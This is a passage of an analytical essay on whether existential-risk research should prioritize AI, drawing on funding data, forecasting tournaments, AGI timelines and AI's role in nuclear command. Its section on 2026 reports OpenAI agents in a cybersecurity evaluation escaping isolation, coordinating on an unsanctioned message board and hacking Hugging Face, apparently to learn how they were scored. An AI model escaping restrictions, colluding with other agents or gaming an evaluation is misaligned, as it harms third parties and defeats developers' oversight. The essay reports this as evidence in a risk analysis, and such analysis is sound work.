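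Coefficient Giving is a much larger funder, and its recent figures show the total rising rapidly but not the share. The table's figures for AI and biosecurity come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published around September. The narrower figures for technical AI safety come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
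| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Technical AI safety alone | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by about September |
| AI's share of AI and biosecurity together | 85% | 84% | – |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity funding also more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so AI's share of the combined total stayed almost the same. The 2026 figures can't be compared directly because the AI figure is a forecast for the whole year and the biosecurity figure covers about eight months. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace, they would pass $200 million for the year, and AI's share would again be about five-sixths.

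AI's share of all Coefficient Giving's grants rose. The funder directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, an increase of over 50 percent. If the total was exactly $1 billion and the increase exactly 50 percent, AI's share grew from about a quarter to just over a third. AI funding therefore grew faster than the funder's total grants, which also cover causes such as malaria and farm animals, but not faster than its biosecurity funding. Two years is also a short period. An informal tally of the funder's public grants suggests that over about five years, AI funding grew while funding for other catastrophic risks stayed roughly level.

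Several other figures for Coefficient Giving's AI grants have been published, and most of the differences come from what each one includes. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), by chief executive Alexander Berger, put technical AI safety grants at roughly $50 million in 2024, close to the $46 million in the letter published a year later. The $168 million figure for the same year covers more kinds of work. From 2024 to 2025, the broad figure doubled and the narrow one more than tripled. Comparing the narrow figure for 2024 with the broad one for 2025 would wrongly suggest that AI grants grew more than sevenfold.

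The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025. The estimate is based on public grants from two funds, one for AI and one called the GCR (global catastrophic risk) Opportunities Fund. It may be too high because the second fund's name suggests that it also supports work on other risks, or too low because it leaves out unpublished grants. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million is better because the funder knows about all its grants, but its description does not make clear how much AI policy work the figure includes.

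Totals from Coefficient Giving's public database are probably too low. Berger warned in 2025 that the database was becoming a less accurate record of the organization's work, because it generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures, the main donor. These other donors supplied about 15 percent of the money in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. By one estimate, the database was at one point missing up to half of 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

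Forecasts from early 2026 are already out of date. In March, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI grants might not increase dramatically that year. Its *Request for proposals biosecurity* (2026), which closed in May, predicted more than $100 million for biosecurity in 2026, and by about September the total had passed $150 million.

Even the correct totals count commitments, which grantees may spend over several years. The 2026 figure includes more than $70 million for Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, to spend over two years. It also appears to include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The jump to more than $1 billion therefore overstates how much more money AI researchers had to spend in 2026.

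Work on AI also overlaps with work on biosecurity. In 2024 Coefficient Giving spent about $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. Governments and AI companies use some of these tests to find out whether AI could help someone start a pandemic. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity program, meanwhile, is concerned about viruses that people might engineer with AI tools. AI's share can therefore depend on how one classifies such work.

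Other funders are smaller but also expanding. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, will direct $350 million to AI safety in 2026, up from $60 million in 2025. It forecasts $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, up from nothing. Part of the foundation's program is for biosecurity. The bulletin covers only AI safety, so its estimates can't be used to calculate AI's share of spending on catastrophic risks. Its figure of $35 million for SFF in 2025 is about the size of the fund's whole round, including grants for other causes.

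### Staff

Counting researchers by subject would show most directly what people in the field work on, but the centers' staff lists rarely include enough information to do this. CSER's page from January 2025 gives the names and ranks of nine research associates and a temporary research assistant, but not their subjects. One could look up their publications, but several people might reasonably belong in two categories. With only ten researchers, moving one from climate change to AI would raise AI's share by ten percentage points.

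The count depends even more on whom one includes. CSER also lists 26 research affiliates, among them Baum and Allan Dafoe, formerly of FHI. Including affiliates would count Baum twice, at CSER and at GCRI, but a count of staff alone might omit people who contribute to CSER's research.

FHI's publications can partly substitute for data on its staff. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists 26 numbered technical reports from 2008 to 2024. Judging mainly by their titles, eight are about AI, or nine counting a report on copying a human brain into a computer. Without that report, two of the eight reports up to 2012 are about AI, five of the ten from 2013 to 2019, and one of the eight after that. One report is about biological security, and none has nuclear war or climate change in its title. The rest include papers on happiness, insurance and how to settle the universe quickly.

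The rise after 2012 fits FHI's turn toward AI, but the later fall is probably misleading. GovAI split off in 2021. FHI also used the series for papers that were too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interests for a journal. Its AI researchers regularly published at conferences instead, so the list may understate how much they did. Six of 13 other papers that FHI preserved from its website are about AI.

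Spin-offs like GovAI distort counts that look at one center at a time. If a center has 20 researchers, 10 of them working on AI, and eight of those 10 leave to found a new institute, AI's share at the center falls from 50 percent to 17 percent, even though all 20 researchers still work on the same subjects.

| | Researchers | Working on AI | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center before the split | 20 | 10 | 50% |
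| Center after the split | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| New AI institute | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Both after the split | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Both, if the institute grows to 12 | 24 | 14 | 58% |

The last row assumes that the institute grows by half while the center stays the same size. Such growth is realistic, at least for a successful spin-off, since GovAI expanded its research team from 11 to 17 in 2025.

MATS, the training program that began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, has grown even more. According to Coefficient Giving, its first group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now has a few dozen full-time staff and trains several groups a year, each with around 100 people. None of this growth would appear in a count of the Stanford initiative's own staff.

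A better count would combine the centers and their spin-offs, include each person once, and divide the time of people who work on several risks among those risks. It would also have to track people who leave for AI companies, or at least report them separately. No such count appears to exist for any year since 2012.

### Public messaging

Public messaging is the easiest evidence to find but the hardest to quantify. No one seems to have systematically counted the subjects covered on the centers' home pages or in their newsletters. Mission statements are a poor substitute for such a count, as FHI's case shows.

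FLI's apparent focus on AI, for example, depends heavily on the source. Its website names AI alongside several other risks. The mission statement in its 2024 annual report does not mention AI. It commits FLI to steering "transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks".

The activities in the annual report are much narrower. Six of the first seven projects are only about AI, including a safety index that grades AI companies, campaigns on autonomous weapons and deepfakes, and an award for three pioneers of AI and computer ethics. The seventh is a joint project with The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Their open letter, signed by nearly 4,000 people, called for action on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

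Climate change also appears in FLI's grants, but as a problem that AI might help to solve. FLI gave ten researchers $15,000 each to study how AI could affect progress on poverty, health care, energy and climate. Counting every mention of climate change would therefore make FLI's messaging look broader than it is.

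## The case for putting AI first

People who want existential-risk work to concentrate on AI usually argue that AI carries more existential risk than any other hazard, that dangerously powerful AI may arrive soon, that people have only a short time to shape it, and that too few people are working on the problem. The first claim is not enough without the others. If AI were the greatest danger but a century away, a center could reasonably spend the next decade on nuclear weapons and return to AI later.

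### AI's share of the risk

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known estimates of the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord described how the risks had changed since the book was published.

| Hazard | Chance over 100 years (2020) | Change by 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
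| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 | Down |

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes at 1 in 6 and attributed more than half of that risk to AI. These figures cover only existential catastrophes. Nuclear war ranks low partly because Ord knew of no established way for a war with today's arsenals to kill everyone, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilization.

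Ord gave no new numbers in 2024 because his earlier estimates were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and none had changed by that much. Nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine and a new arms race became likely. Climate risk had fallen because the most extreme warming looked less probable. The news on pandemics was mixed. Scientists had produced COVID-19 vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

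Ord also saw changes in both directions for AI. The largest technology companies had begun to race each other, which could push them to release systems too early, but governments had started to take the danger seriously. In 2019 the leading systems learned to win games by trial and error, without any information about human values. Language models, by contrast, were trained on vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong, and Ord thought the remaining challenge was to make them care about right and wrong. They were also not inherently agents (systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal), and they might level off near human ability because they learned from human text.

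The last two points are much less reassuring now. Companies have turned language models into agents, as Ord expected they could, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Both changes point toward more risk, so Ord's "mixed" verdict on AI is out of date.

### The Persuasion Tournament

Ord's numbers are one person's judgment. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, collected the judgments of 169 people. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, existential risk in general and other subjects.

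Participants made their own forecasts, then debated them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. It will be decades before anyone can check a forecast for 2100, so the organizers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for good explanations.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table's median forecasts for AI come from a summary by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, and those for nuclear weapons come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

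| By 2100 | AI | Nuclear weapons | Higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% | Nuclear, by almost 2 to 1 |
| Catastrophe, domain experts | 12% | 8% | AI, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | AI, by about 5 to 1 |
| Extinction, domain experts | 3% | 0.55% | AI, by about 5 to 1 |

The ranking depends on the threshold only for the superforecasters. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was more likely to kill nearly everyone. The experts' figures put AI first at both thresholds. However, those figures compare about 30 AI specialists' views on AI with 13 nuclear specialists' views on nuclear weapons. AI may come first simply because the AI specialists who took part were generally more pessimistic than the nuclear specialists.

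Even on the superforecasters' numbers, nuclear war is not clearly a higher priority than AI. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, extinction kills all of them, and any lesser catastrophe kills a tenth. The expected deaths are then about 44 million from AI and 37 million from nuclear weapons. If a lesser catastrophe kills a fifth instead, they are about 58 million from AI and 69 million from nuclear weapons. On these numbers, someone who cares only about people alive today would have little reason to prioritize either risk over the other, while someone who also counts future generations would put AI well ahead.

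The superforecasters and Ord both ranked AI as the greatest risk, but they disagreed about almost everything else. Ord thought AI was 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought it was five times as dangerous. Ord also put engineered pandemics far above nuclear war, but the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

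The institute also asked participants how they would divide resources. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. They also divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody spent anything on catastrophic risks. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of that to nuclear risk, with AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI deserved less money overall but was underfunded at the time. They answered in 2022, before AI safety funding grew rapidly, so they might divide the extra $10,000 differently today.

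### How soon AI might arrive

In 2022 the superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2030. The tournament's AI experts gave it 9 percent. The question counted AGI as having arrived if Nick Bostrom would say that it existed. Both groups thought an earlier arrival would be more dangerous. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent if AGI arrived by 2070, more than four times their unconditional estimate of the risk from AI. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. Anyone who now expects AGI much sooner than the superforecasters did therefore has a reason to revise their low estimates of extinction risk upward.

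The fastest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

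A report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that Anthropic is advancing AI about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. They then extrapolated several trends, including the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028.

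This is thin support for such a precise date. METR would not be surprised by a true speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and several of the extrapolations depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. The group also published quickly and warned that its modeling might contain errors. Its dates change a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

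A larger panel expects much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

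Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since AI could take over research at AI companies years before it outdid leading professionals in every office job. The panel also answered too early to consider METR's report or the autumn's mathematical results, and progress has already outpaced some of its short-term forecasts. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

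The panel's mistake was common. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours and had argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic. Progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027 and now considers that estimate far too low.

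Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, so faster progress on hard problems does not mean everything else will speed up equally. The record is a good reason to expect AGI well before 2050, but not necessarily in 2027. Even 2050 falls within the careers of people entering the field now.

### A short window and too few people

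Timing matters because some dangers may pass before later work can reduce them. Suppose two hazards each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, with the first risk spread evenly over the next century and the second concentrated in the next five years. Someone who starts work in ten years can still address about 90 percent of the first risk but will be too late for the second.

Supporters of putting AI first think it resembles the second hazard. Companies and governments have not settled the laws and norms for AGI, and these will probably be harder to change later. Lifland and colleagues add that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the intended goals. If a company used such a system to build its successors, people might have little chance to correct a mistake. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

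A short window also makes some AI work less useful. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish too late to help if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right. Coefficient Giving has therefore set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams prepare for a range of dates. It thinks most of its AI grants would be worth making even if transformative AI takes longer.

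Coefficient Giving also thinks the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so a grant today may achieve more than the same grant in two years. The growth in funding does not on its own disprove the shortage of people, and can make it worse if funding grows faster than the supply of researchers.

None of this proves that more work would make AI safer. As Hadshar notes, the size of the risk would not matter if nobody could reduce it. The best evidence in Ord's talk that people can reduce it is political. Within about a year and a half, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. Researchers' warnings probably contributed to some of these measures, but it is much harder to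 tell whether the measures have made a catastrophe less likely.

### What 80,000 Hours gave up

80,000 Hours shifted its focus toward AGI in 2025. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to cover many others. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives the reasons for the change: AGI might arrive much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier, relatively few people were working on the risks, and the organization could help more people get involved before laws and norms became harder to change.

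It stopped nearly all research into careers unrelated to AI and told readers to expect no new articles on subjects that don't help the transition to AGI go well. It also reduced its work on building the effective altruism community, raised the bar for listing other jobs on its job board, and warned that it might promote older articles on other subjects less, though they remain online. Work on other risks still qualifies when it is relevant to AGI, as biosecurity often is, because the staff consider how much a project helps AI go better rather than how closely it relates to AI.

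The change affected 80,000 Hours's writing more than its advising or job listings. Advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, and listing a job in nuclear policy does little to stop the staff from finding AI jobs to list. But a writer who spends a month on nuclear policy can't spend it on AI, and 80,000 Hours said it did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well.

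80,000 Hours admitted that other problems would become more neglected and that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. It hoped someone else would start a service for careers in biosecurity or nuclear security. When it announced the decision on an online forum, one reader replied that newer projects could not soon replace an adviser with thirteen years of experience and public trust. The reader argued that if transformative AI was only five years away, the world needed its nuclear and biosecurity experts to do their most effective work now.

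The reader wanted a separate organization for AGI. A staff member answered that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website, but still had to decide how to use the staff and programs it already had. The staff member also conceded that with the new focus, the organization might lose some of its traditional audience, which could even reduce its effect on AI.

Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that AGI was plausible "by 2030". It now writes "within the next decade", because it thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. It kept its narrower focus on AI when it changed the date. That is consistent, since a few more years would still leave little time, but it suggests that the decision to focus on AI never depended much on the 2030 date.

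### What happened in 2026

The fear that AI systems might evade human control began as a theoretical argument. A real example came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. METR found in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

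This is strong evidence that agents can escape their restrictions and cooperate on something their developer does not want. It also fits the theory that a system with an ordinary goal, such as a high score, may do harm to achieve it. It is weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, because the agents do not appear to have been trying to hurt anyone or gain lasting power.

In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. In a message quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Several leading researchers supported the warning, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers's *Top AI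 pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). By November he thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), which also reports the views of many skeptics.

The worry extends beyond a few prominent people. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favor slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Warnings from employees of AI companies are more credible because these employees may know about systems that the public has not seen, and many would lose money if development stopped. But they also talk to each other and react to the same events, so ten warnings in a week are weaker evidence than ten independent warnings would be.

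### Subjective numbers from overlapping circles

The same objection applies to the probabilities, which are personal judgments, many of them from people who know each other. Ord worked at FHI and gave the 2024 talk at an effective altruism conference. 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving have roots in the same movement. Even in the tournament, about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

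Readers raised further doubts in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Estimates can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but even a thousandfold drop would turn 3 percent into 0.003 percent.

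Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had moved the other side much. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues think this is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts can't soon be proved wrong.

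Defenders can reply that people outside these circles also take AI seriously. Few of the superforecasters had any link to effective altruism, and they still ranked AI above nuclear weapons and pathogens as a cause of extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Headlines about the survey gave a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes that finding, while the survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics have misunderstood the method and underrate its reliability. Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting it, but when AI researchers misjudged AI's progress in mathematics, they underestimated it.

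Past accuracy doesn't settle the argument between the superforecasters and the AI experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known answers. Across those 38, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people who did best were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the AI experts had given them 24.6 percent. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI are a reason to doubt their timelines, but they don't show that the experts are right about extinction.

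A center still has to divide its staff, and dividing them equally among the risks would also rest on a guess about the probabilities. People with very different views agree that AI is the most likely cause of extinction, so the evidence for that ranking is fairly robust. The size of the risk is much less certain. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, and only part of the difference is due to Ord counting a longer period and catastrophes short of extinction. A center that believed Ord might move most of its staff to AI, while one that believed the superforecasters might keep a large team on nuclear war.

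## The case that AI matters because it raises other risks

AI could deserve priority even if people never lose control of it, because it might make older dangers worse. For example, AI might help cause a nuclear war by misreading radar data during a crisis, though forecasts like Ord's list AI and nuclear war as separate dangers.

### How much a risk factor contributes

Ord calls a condition of this kind an existential risk factor. It makes an existential catastrophe more likely but need not be the catastrophe itself. In *The Precipice*, he measures a factor's contribution by comparing the world as it is with a world where the factor is as small as possible:

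> contribution of a factor = total existential risk as things stand − total existential risk with the factor at its minimum

Ord's main example is war between great powers. In an interview about the book, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if such a war were impossible. Since he puts the total risk at 1 in 6, great-power war contributes about 1 in 60. He puts the risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000, so on his numbers most of the risk from great-power war must come from something other than nuclear war, such as countries building other dangerous weapons or no longer cooperating against larger risks.

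The contributions of several factors can add up to more than the whole risk. Suppose the total risk is 10 percent. Six percentage points come from wars that end in catastrophe only because an AI system misleads a commander, two from wars in which AI plays no part, and two from AI disasters in peacetime. War and AI each contribute to eight of the ten points, so their contributions add up to 16.

| | Total risk | Reduction |
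| --- | --- | --- |
| As things stand | 10% | – |
| No great-power war | 2% | 8 points |
| No AI | 2% | 8 points |
| Neither | 0% | 10 points |

War and AI contribute 8 points each, which adds up to 16, although there are only 10 points to remove. The 6 points that need both factors are counted twice, because removing either factor is enough to prevent them. Someone who had already abolished war would remove only 2 more points by abolishing AI.

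This makes it harder to set budgets based on each risk's contribution. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes Ord's rule of thumb, which is to fund risks in proportion to their contribution if they are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. That works for separate hazards, but applying it to overlapping factors would count some scenarios twice.

It is also unclear what AI's minimum would be. A world without AI would lack both the dangerous systems and those that help design vaccines or detect cyberattacks. The formula gives the net effect, so AI's contribution would be negative if it prevented more catastrophes than it caused. Nobody appears to have calculated that contribution.

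### The routes from AI to other dangers

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) maps ways AI might raise other risks without reaching human-level ability. Its diagram connects AI to known existential risks with arrows that pass through the relationships and systems AI changes.

Political tension is the most important link in the diagram. If two governments think that whichever leads in AI will dominate the other, they may race to develop it. Each then has a reason to neglect safety, and both have less money and attention for other problems. The race also makes them more suspicious of each other. If the race leads to war, they may use nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen judged that tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk they considered.

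AI can also raise other risks by affecting what information people see and believe. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, and angry posts often do. This polarizes voters and makes their representatives less willing to compromise on laws that might reduce catastrophic risks. False information can persuade people to refuse a vaccine during a pandemic, and convincing fakes let people dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

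AI surveillance might help a repressive government stay in power permanently. Under Ord's definition, that would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen gave cyberattacks a smaller role. They thought AI's effect on cybersecurity mattered for existential risk only because it could worsen relations between states, for instance by giving attackers an advantage over defenders. But AI also makes it easier for groups other than states to attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) describes how AI tools speed up attacks, from studying the target to writing the code that breaks in, and reduce the money and skill attackers need.

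An attack may not even need a human attacker, as OpenAI agents showed when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese security experts that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Mistrust between the two states would make such an incident dangerous even if neither had started it.

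The diagram lists possibilities but does not estimate how likely they are. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen compared the routes partly by counting how many risks each affects, but five weak effects may matter less than one strong one. They called their results highly uncertain. They also set aside most of AI's benefits, so their work cannot show whether AI raises existential risk overall.

Experts surveyed more recently also worry about competition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025. They rated 24 risks, and the five they expected to cause the most severe harm over the next five years included competitive dynamics and dangerous AI capabilities.

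But severe harm is not necessarily existential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms gradually leave society unable to survive a shock. Most routes through politics and information are accumulative and need many more steps to reach a permanent catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against skipping these steps, since an argument that AI could do serious harm does not show that it could cause extinction. It therefore treats human survival, the capacity of civilization and people's ability to make meaningful choices as separate things that AI might destroy.

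Ord also doubts arguments that combine disasters. If two independent disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. This objection mostly doesn't apply to AI as a risk factor, because the spread of AI is not a rare event. Armies and companies already use AI, so it only has to make one other disaster more likely.

### AI in nuclear command and early warning

Nuclear-armed states rely on networks of satellites, radars, computers and communication links to detect an attack, advise leaders and send orders. AI could be used at every stage. Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, puts more weight on how military organizations adopt AI than on an algorithm that decides on its own to launch a weapon, which is where public discussion tends to start. According to its *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear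 Landscape* (2026), governments have found it relatively easy to disavow the idea of such an algorithm, though they have made no formal commitments.

A less dramatic failure could start with a false alarm. Suppose an AI warning system examines 100,000 suspicious signals, only one of which is a real attack. It catches the attack and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other signals. It will raise about 101 alarms, 100 of them false. A commander who has heard that the system is 99.9 percent accurate may think an alarm is almost certainly real, when it is about 99 percent likely to be false. The system's accuracy would also be hard to measure, because nobody has data from a large nuclear missile attack.

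People have caught such mistakes before. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. He had reason to distrust the system because it was new. An officer today might find it harder to overrule a system that had been right for years. AI could therefore produce fewer false alarms and still increase the danger, if commanders became much more likely to believe those that remained.

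The Global Challenges Foundation argues that when one military uses AI to respond faster, its adversaries feel pressure to do the same, which leaves all of them less time for human judgment. Commanders may then follow an AI recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. The foundation considers the use of AI in nuclear command the most serious long-term risk of military AI.

On the other hand, a system that analyzed radar data in seconds could give leaders more time to think. They might use that time to check the warning or to prepare a faster response, depending on their training and orders.

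The evidence for this is indirect. There appears to be no publicly known case in which AI brought a country close to nuclear war. Armies have used AI tools in Ukraine and the Middle East, and researchers, including some at Stanford, have used simulations to study whether language models escalate military crises. But models may behave differently in real command systems, which governments keep secret. Perry World House argues that militaries absorb new technology slowly. If so, the danger may grow more gradually than AI's abilities, and governments still have time to agree on rules.

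### What states have agreed

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement rules out letting a machine decide to launch, but not using software that gives a president bad advice. A president with six minutes to respond to a computer warning of an attack would still formally be in control.

A year later, the UN General Assembly went further with *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to the UN's summary, the resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but such resolutions are not legally binding. The United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military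 Use of AI*. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

Most countries are at least willing to discuss the wider subject. A separate resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, although the United States and Russia opposed it. The American delegation feared it would lead toward centralized global control of the technology. The resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices.

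The United States has been more open to direct talks with China. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September. China affirmed in its account that "AI must be kept under human control", while the United States announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents.

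These arrangements have no enforcement or verification, so Lonergan treats them as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. The incident channel might be useful if an AI system interfered with a command network, because one government could tell the other that it had not ordered an attack. The other government would have to believe the denial for this to help.

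None of the agreements specifies which tasks AI may perform in a nuclear command system or how to test it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. These could include independent reviews, records of the AI's recommendations, and tests of how operators respond to its mistakes.

### Programs that combine AI with other dangers

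The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has organized one of the largest projects on how AI affects other risks. FAS was founded in 1945 by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs, and it still works on nuclear weapons. For 18 months, FAS and the Future of Life Institute, which also provided funding, brought together people from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss AI's effect on biological, cyber, nuclear and military risks.

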